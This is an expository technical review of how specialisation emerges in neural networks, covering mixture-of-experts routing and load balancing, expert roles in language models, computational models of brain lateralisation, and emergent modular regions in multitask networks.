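Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and squared errors of 1.0 and 0.6:

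1. The values of exp(−½e²) are 0.607 and 0.741.
2. Dividing each by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.45 and 0.55.
3. The gate computes a score for each expert and converts the scores into weights. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to rᵢ − gᵢ, which is −0.05 for the first expert and +0.05 for the second.
4. With a learning rate of 1, the gate weights become 0.475 and 0.525. If the same input came back and the errors had not changed, the responsibilities would be 0.43 and 0.57.

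The gate's choice depends on the input, so the second expert also gains weight on similar inputs.

In this example, the better expert has the larger share of responsibility but takes a slightly smaller step, because it has less error left to correct. Its step, which is its responsibility times its error, is 0.43, compared with 0.45 for the other expert. When both errors are large, as they often are early in training, the better expert takes the larger step. For example, squared errors of 4 and 9 give responsibilities of 0.92 and 0.08, and steps of 1.85 and 0.23.

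Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The vowels formed two pairs of easily confused sounds, and each expert could separate sounds only with a straight line. At first, all the experts moved towards the best single line for all four vowels, much as Saad and Solla's student units all settled on the same blend. Small differences between the experts then grew until some separated one pair of vowels and some the other.

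A mixture of four experts identified 90% of vowels from new speakers, the same as an ordinary network, but needed only about half as many passes through the data. In every run with four or eight experts, only two or three stayed in use, so the task determined the number of roles.

### Collapse and load balancing

Most modern mixtures use a router, a gate that selects only one or a few experts for each input. The other experts don't process that input or learn from it. This saves computation but increases the risk from an early advantage. An expert that the router favours gets more training, improves faster and is then selected for even more inputs. In the worst case, one expert handles every input, and a layer with four equal experts uses only a quarter of its capacity.

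Designers usually prevent this collapse with a load-balancing loss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simple version:

Σᵢ (ḡᵢ − 1/N)²

N is the number of experts and ḡᵢ is expert i's average gate weight over a batch of inputs. With four experts, the loss is 0.75 if one expert receives the whole batch and 0 if all four have equal averages.

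However, equal averages do not require specialisation. Suppose a batch contains equal amounts of chemistry, law, poetry and computer code. The loss is 0 whether each subject has its own expert or the router spreads every subject evenly across all four experts. If the batch contains only chemistry, the loss is 0.75 when the router sends it all to a chemistry expert and 0 when the router spreads it evenly. Balancing small batches can therefore scatter similar inputs across experts.

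Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick use this kind of reasoning to explain a 2025 result by Qiu and colleagues, whose models stopped specialising by topic when the balancing loss applied to small batches instead of large ones. They describe each input's internal state as a part shared by the whole batch plus an individual part. The load balances only if the shared part raises every expert's score equally, so that it no longer affects which expert the router chooses. In a chemistry batch, the shared part would include whatever marks the text as chemistry. Their proof assumes small router scores, and they did not train models to test the explanation.

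According to *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that standard balancing losses made experts overlap and routing too uniform. They found that adding a loss that discouraged overlap improved specialisation by up to 23.8%.

### When identical experts diverge

*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) analyses why experts with the same design do not all learn the same function. Its artificial data fall into clusters. Each input contains a marker for its cluster, a feature whose sign gives the correct answer, a misleading feature taken from another cluster and given a random sign, and noise.

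A single expert cannot solve this task, because the meaning of a feature depends on the cluster. Suppose the useful feature is u in cluster 1 and v in cluster 2. An input with +u and −v then has the answer "yes" in cluster 1 and "no" in cluster 2, and reversing both signs reverses both answers. Each expert adds up separate contributions from the parts of the input, so the cluster marker can raise or lower the total but cannot change which feature matters. To be right in both clusters, the expert would have to give (+u, −v) a higher total than (−u, +v) in cluster 1 and a lower total in cluster 2. Chen and colleagues prove that any single expert of this kind gets at least 12.5% of new inputs wrong when the misleading features are as strong as the useful ones.

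A mixture of experts can solve the task in two stages. At first, the router's weights are zero and added noise sends inputs to experts at random, so the experts differ only in their starting weights. Their units use φ(z) = z³, which has a slope of 3z², so an expert whose starting weights match one feature twice as well as another initially learns that feature four times as fast and soon specialises in it. A linear unit has the same slope for every feature, so a better starting match doesn't make it learn a feature faster.

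In the second stage, the router learns the cluster markers and sends each cluster to the experts that handle it well. The training method also rescales the experts' update steps so that experts receiving many inputs do not learn faster than those receiving few, which removes the feedback loop that causes collapse.

The experts need separate weights for this to work. Modules that share one set tend to become generalists, as *The Generalist Brain Module* reports.

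These are the average results for data with four clusters:

| Network | Accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One linear expert | 68.71% | – |
| One non-linear expert | 79.48% | – |
| Eight linear experts | 92.99% | 1.300 |
| Eight non-linear experts | 99.46% | 0.098 |

Dispatch entropy is 0 when each expert receives inputs from only one cluster and about 1.39 when every expert receives an even mixture of clusters. Linear experts could represent a perfect solution, but training did not find it. A load-balancing loss raised their accuracy only to 93.81%, so uneven load was not the main cause of their errors.

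In one non-linear run with perfect accuracy, four experts took one cluster each and the other four received no inputs. As with the vowels, the data determined the number of roles.

Chen and colleagues also found signs that clusters matter in real data. Mixtures were no more accurate than single networks on the usual CIFAR-10 task. But when the task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated, a mixture of four ResNet-18 networks reached 92.60% accuracy, compared with 88.23% for a single network. The kinds of object form clusters in the rotation task because the signs of rotation differ between, say, frogs and ships.

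In a test on English, French and Russian reviews and posts, the router received no language labels, yet 99.8% of the texts it sent to one expert were English. Another expert received mostly French, and the other two received substantial mixtures of languages. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) extends the theory to tasks whose answer is a number instead of a class.

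### What experts do in language models

In large language models, experts usually replace one part of each layer, and the router selects experts separately for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies, mostly of models with 8 to 32 experts, found little specialisation by topic among the experts. It also cites models in which random routing worked about as well as learned routing. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that experts have specialised.

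Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found more specialisation by looking for narrower roles. For hundreds of experts in three models, they collected the texts on which each expert contributed most to the model's internal state. A language model described each expert's role in one sentence, and a second used that description to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect.

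Some experts specialised in a topic, such as patent law, but many handled a narrower task. One completed chemical names after fragments such as "-amine", another closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a third continued phrases after "and". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small tasks more than in broad topics or individual tokens.

They then wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. These results are good evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert is active, but not that the model depends on it.

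A second argument that experts have narrow roles is weaker. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters. But splitting a category into smaller ones can raise this score and never lower it, so some of the increase would appear regardless of what the experts did.

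Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from nine subject areas and found that two to five experts per layer received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in every area. The sets of most-used experts in two areas overlapped by about 0.87 on average, which means that a model using eight experts would share seven or eight of them between areas. In one model, disabling the dominant experts in any one of the layers they highlight reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

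However, they measured routing only at the last token of each prompt. If the questions ended in similar ways, the selected experts would overlap more there than earlier in the prompt. They also did not disable other experts for comparison, so the experiment shows that the model needs the dominant experts, but not that it needs them more than others.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found clearer differences between subjects by looking at the units inside experts. The analysis focused on the 1% of units that responded most selectively to each subject. In six models, a tenth of the experts held between 53% and 84% of these units, compared with about 10% if the units had been spread evenly.

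Both results can be true, because a few experts may do work needed for almost every text while others hold most of the units for a particular subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that their dominant experts responded to words such as "the" and "which", but they describe technical terms as scattered across many of the other experts.

Overlap also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing on Hebrew and English and found that 73.4% of experts in a Nemotron model had no clear preference for either language, against 43.8% in a Qwen model. Training settings also affect specialisation. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measured specialisation by removing experts and found that it rose slightly when the training data repeated, but fell with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

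### Does the router create the roles?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialisation comes from the model's internal states and not from the router itself. A typical router multiplies a token's internal state h by a fixed table of weights P, so the difference between the scores of two tokens is P(h₁ − h₂). If the states are nearly equal, so are the scores, and the tokens go to similar experts. However, different states can also produce similar scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in five models.

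Routing need not follow either words or topics. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated similar experts in the first layer whether the context was everyday life or programming, but increasingly different ones in later layers. In another experiment, three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions that 60 other models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. When two of the 60 models solved the same problem, their solutions activated sets of experts that overlapped by only about 60%, no more than when one model solved different problems. The way a solution is written apparently affects routing as much as the problem does. All the problems were mathematical, though, so this does not rule out a division between mathematics and other subjects.

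The argument explains routing in a finished model, but not why the internal states took that form. The states, router and experts develop together, so the need to divide work between experts may have shaped the states.

### Do the same roles return with a new seed?

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that experts, like hidden units, can be reordered without changing the network's output, as long as their gate weights are reordered with them. After matching the experts in independently trained networks, they found that loss stayed low along the straight line between the networks' weights. This suggests that the matched experts have compatible functions, but it does not show what those functions are.

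*PRISM* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a vision model whose experts learn from several existing models, called teachers. After matching the experts across seeds, it found that different groups of experts again served different teachers, though the division was less clear in the deepest layer. But the teachers already divide the training, so the result may not apply to ordinary text.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) trained a language model with 559 million weights on three seeds. Average specialisation scores varied little between seeds, and the training recipe affected them more than the type of router did. But individual experts could still have had different roles in each run. Herbst and colleagues found the same broad types of role in three different language models, but did not match individual experts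 across them. It is therefore unclear whether retraining OLMoE would produce a particular expert again, such as the one that closes brackets.

### Competition without separate experts

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, bring similar competition to standard networks without adding experts or a learned router. They divide a layer's units into modules, such as four modules in a layer of 512 units, and allow only the most active module to pass on its output. If Aₖ is the overall strength of module k's activity, its share of an input is

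qₖ = exp(Aₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the shares more unequal. Training adds two objectives to the usual classification loss:

concentrate each input on a few modules: minimise the average of H(q)

send different inputs to different modules: maximise H(q̄)

H(q) = −Σ qₖ log qₖ is the entropy of the shares, which is 0 when one module has everything and highest when all the shares are equal. The average shares over a batch are q̄. The routing loss is therefore the average of H(q) minus H(q̄). With two inputs and two modules, it works like this:

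| Shares of first input | Shares of second input | Average H(q) | H(q̄) | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.37 |

Only the third arrangement, which divides the inputs, lowers the loss. Training therefore rewards specialisation directly, unlike in networks that form functional regions without a gate. But the routing loss does not use class labels, so it does not specify which inputs should go together.

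The main test used a small image classifier with four modules in the second of its three hidden fully connected layers. Its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and its most active module was 0.649, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. It was 0.036 when the ordinary network's units were grouped in the same way. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

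The groupings also partly recurred across separate training runs. When two classes shared a module in a four-module network, they also shared one in a separately trained eight-module network 28% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance.

The loss of accuracy depends on the layer and the number of modules. With 16 modules in the second layer, accuracy was 56.81%. Dividing the first layer also reduced accuracy, by 3.04 points according to the paper's text but by 1.64 when calculated from the results table. Dividing both later layers raised accuracy from 58.12% to 59.42% in one run, but accuracy fell to 36.24% when all the modules were active at once, which shows that they had not learned to work together.

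Rossigneux and Haroun also removed each module and compared the damage to the classes that mainly used it with the damage to other classes. In the second layer, a module's own classes lost 10.99 points more than the others, but the gap was almost as large in the ordinary network, at 10.58 points. The second-layer modules therefore differed far more in which classes activated them than in which classes depended on them. The third layer gave clearer evidence of specialisation, with a gap of 18.15 points, compared with 6.77 in the ordinary network.

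## What makes the two halves of a bilateral network differ?

The experts in a mixture compete through a gate. In models of the brain's two hemispheres, the halves can compete directly by suppressing each other's activity. When the halves of one such model differed only in their random starting weights, strong suppression led them to divide the work about equally. A small built-in difference gave most of the work to one side. In some more recent models, the halves differ because the training objective gives each a different job.

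### Hemispheres and the corpus callosum

In most people, the left hemisphere is dominant for language and the control of hand movements, and the right for spatial information and facial expression. Researchers call this specialisation lateralisation. Levitan (1999), in *Mathematical Modeling of Lateralization and Asymmetries in Cortical Maps*, distinguishes lateralisation in an individual, where a function relies more on one side of the brain, from lateralisation in a population, where most individuals favour the same side. Random differences could explain only lateralisation in an individual, because if the side for language were random, about half of all people would have it on the right.

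The usual arrangement is not the only one possible. If surgeons remove an infant's left hemisphere, the right can become highly skilled at language.

The corpus callosum is the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, mostly linking each region to the matching region on the other side. Researchers disagree about whether it mainly excites or inhibits the opposite hemisphere. The cells that send signals across it are mostly excitatory, meaning they raise the activity of the cells they reach. But in direct measurements, one hemisphere often inhibits the other. Both can be true if the fibres excite cells that inhibit their neighbours.

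Levitan describes a study of more than 100 animals that compared the sensory maps on the two sides of the brain. In a sensory map, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on, for example, the skin. The maps were completely lateralised in 40% of the animals, and most of the others had partial lateralisation or a mosaic in which each side dominated in different patches. Cutting the callosum, which connects the hemispheres, generally removed some or all of these differences, so the connection seems to help maintain them.

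### Three models with paired hemispheres

James Reggia's group at the University of Maryland built three models to test what could cause lateralisation. Each has two regions joined by a simulated corpus callosum.

Reggia, Goodall and Shkuro (1998), in *Computational Studies of Lateralization of Phoneme Sequence Generation*, trained a model to read 50 one-syllable words aloud by producing their sounds in the right order, then tested the whole model and each half alone. Shevtsova and Reggia (1999), in *A Neural Network Model of Lateralization during Letter Identification*, trained a model to recognise letters on the left, in the centre or on the right of its visual field. As in the brain, each side of the visual field sent signals to the opposite hemisphere.

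These two models produced similar results. Lateralisation favoured the side that was larger, more excitable (more responsive to the same input) or faster to learn, and it was strongest when the callosum was strongly inhibitory.

The third model, from *A Computational Model of Lateralization and Asymmetries in Cortical Maps* (Levitan and Reggia, 2000), learns sensory maps without being given correct answers. Levitan's thesis, which describes the model in detail, gives it two sheets of 256 units that receive signals from the same sensory surface. Each point on the surface connects to 37 units in each sheet. Each unit also connects through the callosum to the matching unit in the other sheet and to that unit's neighbours.

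At each training step, the program stimulates a patch of seven neighbouring points and lets the activity settle. The weight from each sensory point to each unit it reaches then changes by

Δw = η(s − w)a

where s is the activity of the sensory point, a is the activity of the unit and η is the learning rate. An active unit's weights move towards the current pattern of stimulation, so it will respond more strongly to the same patch next time. If a is zero, the weights stay the same. A unit that the other sheet has silenced therefore learns nothing about that patch.

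Levitan varied the callosal strength K from −4, which is strongly inhibitory, to 3, which is strongly excitatory.

### Equal halves with different random weights

When the sheets differed only in their random starting weights, the result depended on K. With an excitatory, absent or weakly inhibitory callosum, both sheets learned a complete map of the surface. The two maps were mirror images, so the sheets did the same job. This changed abruptly at about K = −1.4. With stronger inhibition, each sheet mapped a mosaic of patches, and the patches in one sheet filled the gaps in the other.

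At K = −2, the left sheet had a well-organised map of 39% of the surface, and the right sheet of 45%. Levitan measured the overlap with the score

(shared area − unshared area) / combined area

which is 1 for identical maps and −1 for maps with no overlap. The score was −0.97, so the sheets shared only about 1.5% of the area they covered between them. This is a clear division of labour between halves that started out interchangeable.

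Levitan's separate score for lateralisation was close to zero because it only compares how well organised the two maps are. A researcher who relied on it would miss the division.

Levitan explains the abrupt change by analysing the total activity of each sheet. A simpler example shows the idea. Let x and y be the activities of the two sides, I the input that both receive and c the strength of the inhibition between them:

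dx/dt = I − x − cy

dy/dt = I − y − cx

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference x − y changes at the rate (c − 1)(x − y). If c is below 1, any difference shrinks and the sides end up equally active, but if c is above 1, even a tiny difference grows until one side falls silent.

This would also explain the mosaic. Random weights give the left sheet a slight advantage on some patches and the right sheet a slight advantage on others. With strong inhibition, the sheet with the advantage suppresses the other, so only that sheet learns the patch.

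Equal halves may not always divide the surface so evenly. Levitan used the same seed for most runs and chose it because it produced the least lateralisation when the sheets had equal settings, so other seeds must have produced more. Runs with several other seeds still confirmed the main findings.

Damaging one sheet showed that inhibition had kept the other from mapping as much of the surface as it could. At K = −2, Levitan silenced a block of 64 units in the right sheet. The left sheet's map grew from 39% of the surface to 43% immediately, and to 59% after more training.

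### Small built-in differences

Levitan also gave the left sheet various advantages. These are the shares of the surface that each sheet mapped well at K = −2:

| Difference between the sheets | Left map | Right map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights only | 39% | 45% |
| Left is 5% more sensitive to input | 70% | 17% |
| Left has 256 units, right has 144 | 73% | 23% |
| Each sensory point reaches 37 units on the left, 61 on the right | 100% | 16% |

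With an excitatory callosum, both maps were complete in all four cases. The built-in differences therefore affected the final maps only when the sheets inhibited each other.

A 5% advantage in sensitivity has such a large effect because it applies to every patch. It can outweigh the right sheet's small random leads, so the left sheet wins most of the surface. The maps still barely overlapped, so the sheets divided the work, but unequally.

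In the last row, the overlap score was −0.69, as expected if the right sheet's 16% duplicated part of the left sheet's complete map. The right sheet did not contribute a separate part of the map, so this system is lopsided rather than specialised.

That case also shows that the more active side does not always dominate. The right sheet was more active on average, but its connections spread each patch over a wider area. Inhibition from the left sheet's compact response broke this wide response into scattered spots, so the right sheet could not form a smooth map.

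### When a faster learner keeps its lead

In the map model, a higher learning rate gave only a temporary advantage. The left sheet learned ten times as fast as the right, and after 16,000 training inputs its map was much better organised, unless inhibition was strong. After 123,000 inputs, the two maps were about equally well organised.

In the reading model, by contrast, the faster side kept its advantage. Reggia and colleagues call this a "race to learn", and Levitan attributes the difference between the models to the type of learning. The reading model learned by correcting an error shared by both halves. Once one half could produce the right sounds, no error was left to train the other, as in the race between two hidden units. The map model had no shared error, so the slower sheet could keep learning until it caught up.

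Two kinds of competition can therefore make the halves differ. One half can remove the error the other would have learned from, or it can suppress the activity the other needs in order to learn. In the map model, only suppression had a lasting effect.

### Does a slow callosum cause lateralisation?

Another explanation for lateralisation is the time signals take to cross between the hemispheres, which tends to be longer in larger brains. Ringo and colleagues proposed in 1994 that long delays make each hemisphere more likely to work alone. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013) reanalysed the model behind this proposal in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*.

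Ringo and colleagues trained networks with two halves to map one string of binary digits to another. Signals took one time step to travel within a half and either one or ten steps to cross between halves. Different networks had between 15 and 75 steps to answer. After training, they cut the connections between the halves. Among networks with little time to answer, the cut did less damage to those with the ten-step delay, which suggested that their halves worked more independently.

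Cipollini and Cottrell found a simpler explanation, which is that the longer delay postponed cooperation but did not otherwise change it. With a delay of ten steps, information reaches the other half nine steps later than with a delay of one. A network with the long delay and 24 steps to answer therefore has 14 steps left to use the information, the same as a network with the short delay and 15 steps. When Cipollini and Cottrell shifted the short-delay results by nine steps, the two curves overlapped.

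The original model also had a design problem. Both halves sent signals to the same output units with a delay of only one step, so they could coordinate their answers without the callosum. Cipollini and Cottrell confirmed in simulations that the halves depended on each other even in networks trained without callosal connections.

Cipollini and Cottrell propose that unreliable timing matters more than long delays. Many callosal fibres are very thin early in life, which makes the timing of their signals erratic. The hemispheres might therefore develop separately at first and cooperate more as the fibres mature. To test this, they trained 25 networks with noise in the signals between the halves and 25 without. The noisy networks learned more slowly and made more errors, but cutting the connections between their halves impaired them less.

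This supports the idea that unreliable connections make the halves more independent, but halves can be independent without being specialised. A network can still work after the cut because each half can do the whole task. Like separately trained copies, halves that develop independently may differ only by chance.

### Halves trained on fine and coarse labels

Rajagopalan and colleagues asked whether training the two halves on different kinds of label improved the whole network. Using photographs from the CIFAR-100 data set, they trained one half on fine labels such as "seal" and the other on coarse labels such as "sea creature". They then froze both halves and trained new output layers that could use features from both.

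These are the average results for halves with a ResNet design:

| Network | Fine labels | Coarse labels |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on both kinds of label | 67.81% | 78.25% |
| One network trained on one kind only | 67.81% | 75.87% |
| Unspecialised pair trained jointly on both | 68.80% | 78.82% |
| Specialised pair | 71.35% | 80.71% |
| Ensemble of two ordinary networks with different seeds | 72.15% | 81.80% |

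The specialised pair beat the jointly trained pair by 2.55 points on fine labels and 1.89 on coarse ones, with the same number of weights. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that specialisation matters, but the halves of the specialised pair were also trained separately, which alone could explain the gain. Jeffares and colleagues found that separate training can beat joint training even when every network learns the same task.

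The ensemble results also support this. The ensemble averaged the outputs of two networks that were trained separately on both kinds of label and differed only in their seeds. It beat the specialised pair by 0.80 points on fine labels and 1.09 on coarse ones. With another network design, VGG, the ensemble did better on fine labels (57.81% against 56.09%), but the specialised pair did better on coarse ones (71.57% against 70.68%).

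Specialised halves can therefore work well together, but ordinary copies that differ by chance can do just as well or better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because the ensemble's networks had learned from both kinds of label and the ensemble combined their answers differently. A fairer test would freeze two ordinary networks with different seeds and train the same new output layers on their combined features. If these networks matched the specialised pair, the specialised pair's advantage over the jointly trained pair would probably come from separate training.

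The specialised halves learned features useful to each other. Alone, the coarse half reached 75.87% accuracy on coarse labels, and adding the fine half's features raised this to 80.71%. In the examples that Rajagopalan and colleagues examined, the fine half tended to focus on small details and the coarse half on larger areas.

Specialisation does not always help. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe a 2021 network by Mayan and colleagues that learned the same kind of task with a single loss. Giving the two halves different settings made them specialise, but the network was no better than ordinary ones.

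### Two controllers for two arms

*Communication in modular robotic motor control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether identical halves would specialise without separate objectives. The controller has two recurrent modules of 64 units each, which operate two simulated arms with 12 muscles in total. Both modules receive the same sensory information and can influence every muscle. In each trial, one arm had to reach for a target or hold its position against a disturbance.

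The modules could exchange signals immediately, after a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds, or not at all. Li and colleagues also trained a single network of 128 units. In a second experiment, one arm had to reach while the other held still. These are the average success rates:

| Controller | One arm active | Both arms active |
|---|---|---|
| Two modules, delayed communication | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| Two modules, immediate communication | 77.5% | 66.2% |
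| Two modules, no communication | 87.6% | 78.4% |
| One network | 68.9% | 48.0% |

Two modules did much better than one network, even without communication between them. The single network had exactly as many weights as the two modules without communication, so the number of weights does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that delays may help by making each module less dependent on the other's current state, but they did not test this.

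Li and colleagues also looked for a division of labour in two ways. They first measured whether each module contributed more to the arm on the opposite side, as each hemisphere does in the brain. With immediate communication, the average preference for that arm was 0.018, compared with 0.0001 without communication. The difference was statistically significant but very small.

They then disabled each module to see whether this affected one arm more than the other. The average double-dissociation score was 0.11 with communication and 0.05 without, but the scores varied widely and the difference was not significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the modules did not show stable functional specialisation.

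However, averaging over runs is a poor test for this kind of specialisation. As with identical branches, chance should decide the roles, so a module that specialised in one arm would control the opposite arm in about half of the runs and the arm on the same side in the rest. The average preference would then be near zero even if the modules had specialised in every run. Measuring the strength of the preference in each run, regardless of direction, would avoid this problem.

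Disabling one half can also give misleading results when the halves communicate. In their earlier arm controller, Rinaldo and colleagues found that damage near the input of one half also impaired the healthy half, because faulty signals passed through the artificial callosum. When they removed the callosum and retrained the controller for one epoch, its reaching recovered almost fully, but it remained much worse at holding a position. They suggest that the dominant half could manage reaching by itself.

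### A memory model with assigned sides

In *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory*, Jeong (2026) argues that inhibition makes the two halves of a language-model architecture specialise. The model is a small transformer with a left and a right memory bank, and it learns two kinds of sequence. In one, each letter determines the next according to a fixed code, which the model has to memorise. In the other, digits count upwards and return to 0 after 9.

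Each bank updates itself using its own contents and, depending on the version, adds the other bank's contents, subtracts them or ignores them. Jeong calls these versions excitatory, inhibitory and split-brain. The balance between the banks is

(left activity − right activity) / (left activity + right activity)

which is 1 when only the left bank is active and −1 when only the right bank is.

| Connection between banks | Balance on letters | Balance on digits | Accuracy on mixed sequences |
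|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −1.00 | 94.4% |
| Inhibitory | 1.00 | −1.00 | 94.4% |
| Excitatory | −0.82 | −0.93 | 95.8% |

With excitatory connections, the right bank took over both tasks. The banks divided the tasks completely with inhibitory connections, but also with no connection, so the division did not require inhibition. The excitatory version was the most accurate, so dividing the tasks did not improve accuracy.

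More importantly, an extra loss term assigned the division between the banks in all three versions. It used labels for the two kinds of sequence to reward the model for directing attention to the left bank on letters and to the right bank on digits. The routing loss of Rossigneux and Haroun, by contrast, did not specify which side to use. Jeong acknowledges that the extra loss breaks the symmetry between the banks. The results therefore show which connections allow an assigned division to form, but not whether identical banks would specialise on their own.

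A follow-up, *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026), used a different memory task, recalling arbitrary pairs of items, alongside counting. With inhibitory connections and the same kind of extra loss, the banks did not separate in 30 epochs, and about 25% of attention still went to the wrong bank. When Jeong added a buffer that kept a running average of recent context, that share fell to 0.2%, mostly in a single epoch.

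Jeong concludes that the buffer breaks the symmetry and inhibition then amplifies the difference. But every version with the buffer also had inhibition, so the experiment cannot show that both were needed. The scores are also hard to interpret, because Jeong reports almost the same 25% for an ordinary transformer with no memory banks. The separation did not improve accuracy on the recall task, which was about 5% in every version.

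### Predicting activity in the left hemisphere

Language models can also show a left–right difference without having two halves. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) used the internal activity of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, at ten stages of its training to predict brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince*.

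As training progressed, the predictions became better for the left hemisphere than for the right. This difference appeared at about the time the model learned to prefer grammatical sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?", to ungrammatical versions. The difference did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic or matching brackets. The pattern was similar in two Pythia models, and with French and Chinese listeners.

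The asymmetry is in the brain data, not in the model. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used the same model to predict activity in both hemispheres, fitting a separate formula for each small region of the brain. If the left hemisphere responds more to grammar, a model that represents grammar better will predict the left hemisphere better, even if grammatical information is spread evenly across the model's units.

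## Do large networks form functional regions without being told to?

Most neural networks are built without separate halves, parallel branches or a gate, but after training on varied tasks they often contain groups of units that matter much more for some abilities than for others. These groups share many units, and the usual way of finding them makes them look more separate than they are.

### Faces and objects in one network

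In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues asked why the human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces. They trained one convolutional network to recognise both faces and objects. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same design and describes it in more detail. A single output layer covered 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object, and no part of the network was built specifically for faces.

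Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in each layer of a trained network by their importance to face recognition and to object recognition, then ablated the top-ranked filters for each task. Losing the face filters harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and losing the object filters did the reverse. This double dissociation was weak in the early layers, which served both tasks, and stronger in the later ones.

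Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa, so the two tasks seem to need different features. When Dobs and colleagues replaced faces with other categories, such as food and cars, the network also separated these from objects, but to varying degrees.

A network may develop specialised units without being trained on separate tasks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) examines a network that learned, without category labels, to match altered copies of the same image. Some of its units responded mainly to faces. The more strongly a category activated these units, the more their removal harmed recognition of that category (correlation −0.61). Silencing the face units in the first five layers also weakened the response to faces in the sixth, so later face units depend on earlier ones.

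### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

In 2019, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks of the kind they often give to monkeys. These included responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, remembering a stimulus and deciding which of two was stronger. Each network had 256 recurrent units and received a signal indicating which task to perform.

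To find out which units took part in which tasks, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied between the stimuli in a task. A unit that responds the same way to every stimulus scores 0. Each unit had 20 scores, one for each task, which the researchers rescaled so that the highest was 1. A clustering program then grouped units with similar patterns of scores and found about 15 clusters in the network the researchers studied most closely.

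Ablation showed that the clusters corresponded to steps that several tasks share, not to individual tasks. One cluster mattered mainly for tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Another was active both when the network made decisions about stimuli and when it had to remember a stimulus.

In two of the tasks, the network had to judge one type of stimulus and ignore another. One group of units worked mainly on the first task, a second group on the second task, and a third group on both. Without the first group, the network failed the first task but still performed the other decision tasks. Without the third group, it did worse on all the decision tasks. The first two groups also inhibited each other, like the two sheets in Levitan's map model, but their inhibition developed during training.

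Later work has linked clusters to particular moments within a task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), ablating one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. The ablation changed the network's activity greatly during the response, but not while the stimulus was present. However, *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (2023) found that a cluster's importance to a task could depend on the type of stimulus.

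The 2019 group also trained 256 networks with different combinations of design choices. Those that learned all the tasks had from 2 to 30 clusters, the minimum and maximum the clustering program allowed. The choice of φ affected this number most. More than 80% of networks whose φ keeps rising with the total, such as ReLU, had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those whose φ levels off had only two. The researchers could not explain this. Goldt and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in small student networks, where units that level off specialised more readily.

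The order of training mattered too. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a penalty on changing weights that were important to earlier tasks, more units took part in both of the tasks that required ignoring a stimulus. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks showed a similar overlap.

### Facts, word senses and tasks in language models

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for specialised units in two language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. They tested three functions: telling apart the senses of a word, recognising true facts, and performing tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They divided these into 576 yes-or-no problems. For each problem, they measured how well each unit's activity predicted the answer and selected the 1% of units in each layer that predicted it best.

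In untrained networks, the selections shared about 1% of their units, as expected for two random selections of 1%. After pretraining, the selections for two problems of the same kind overlapped much more than those for problems of different kinds. However, some units were good at both facts and tasks, and this overlap was also well above that in untrained networks.

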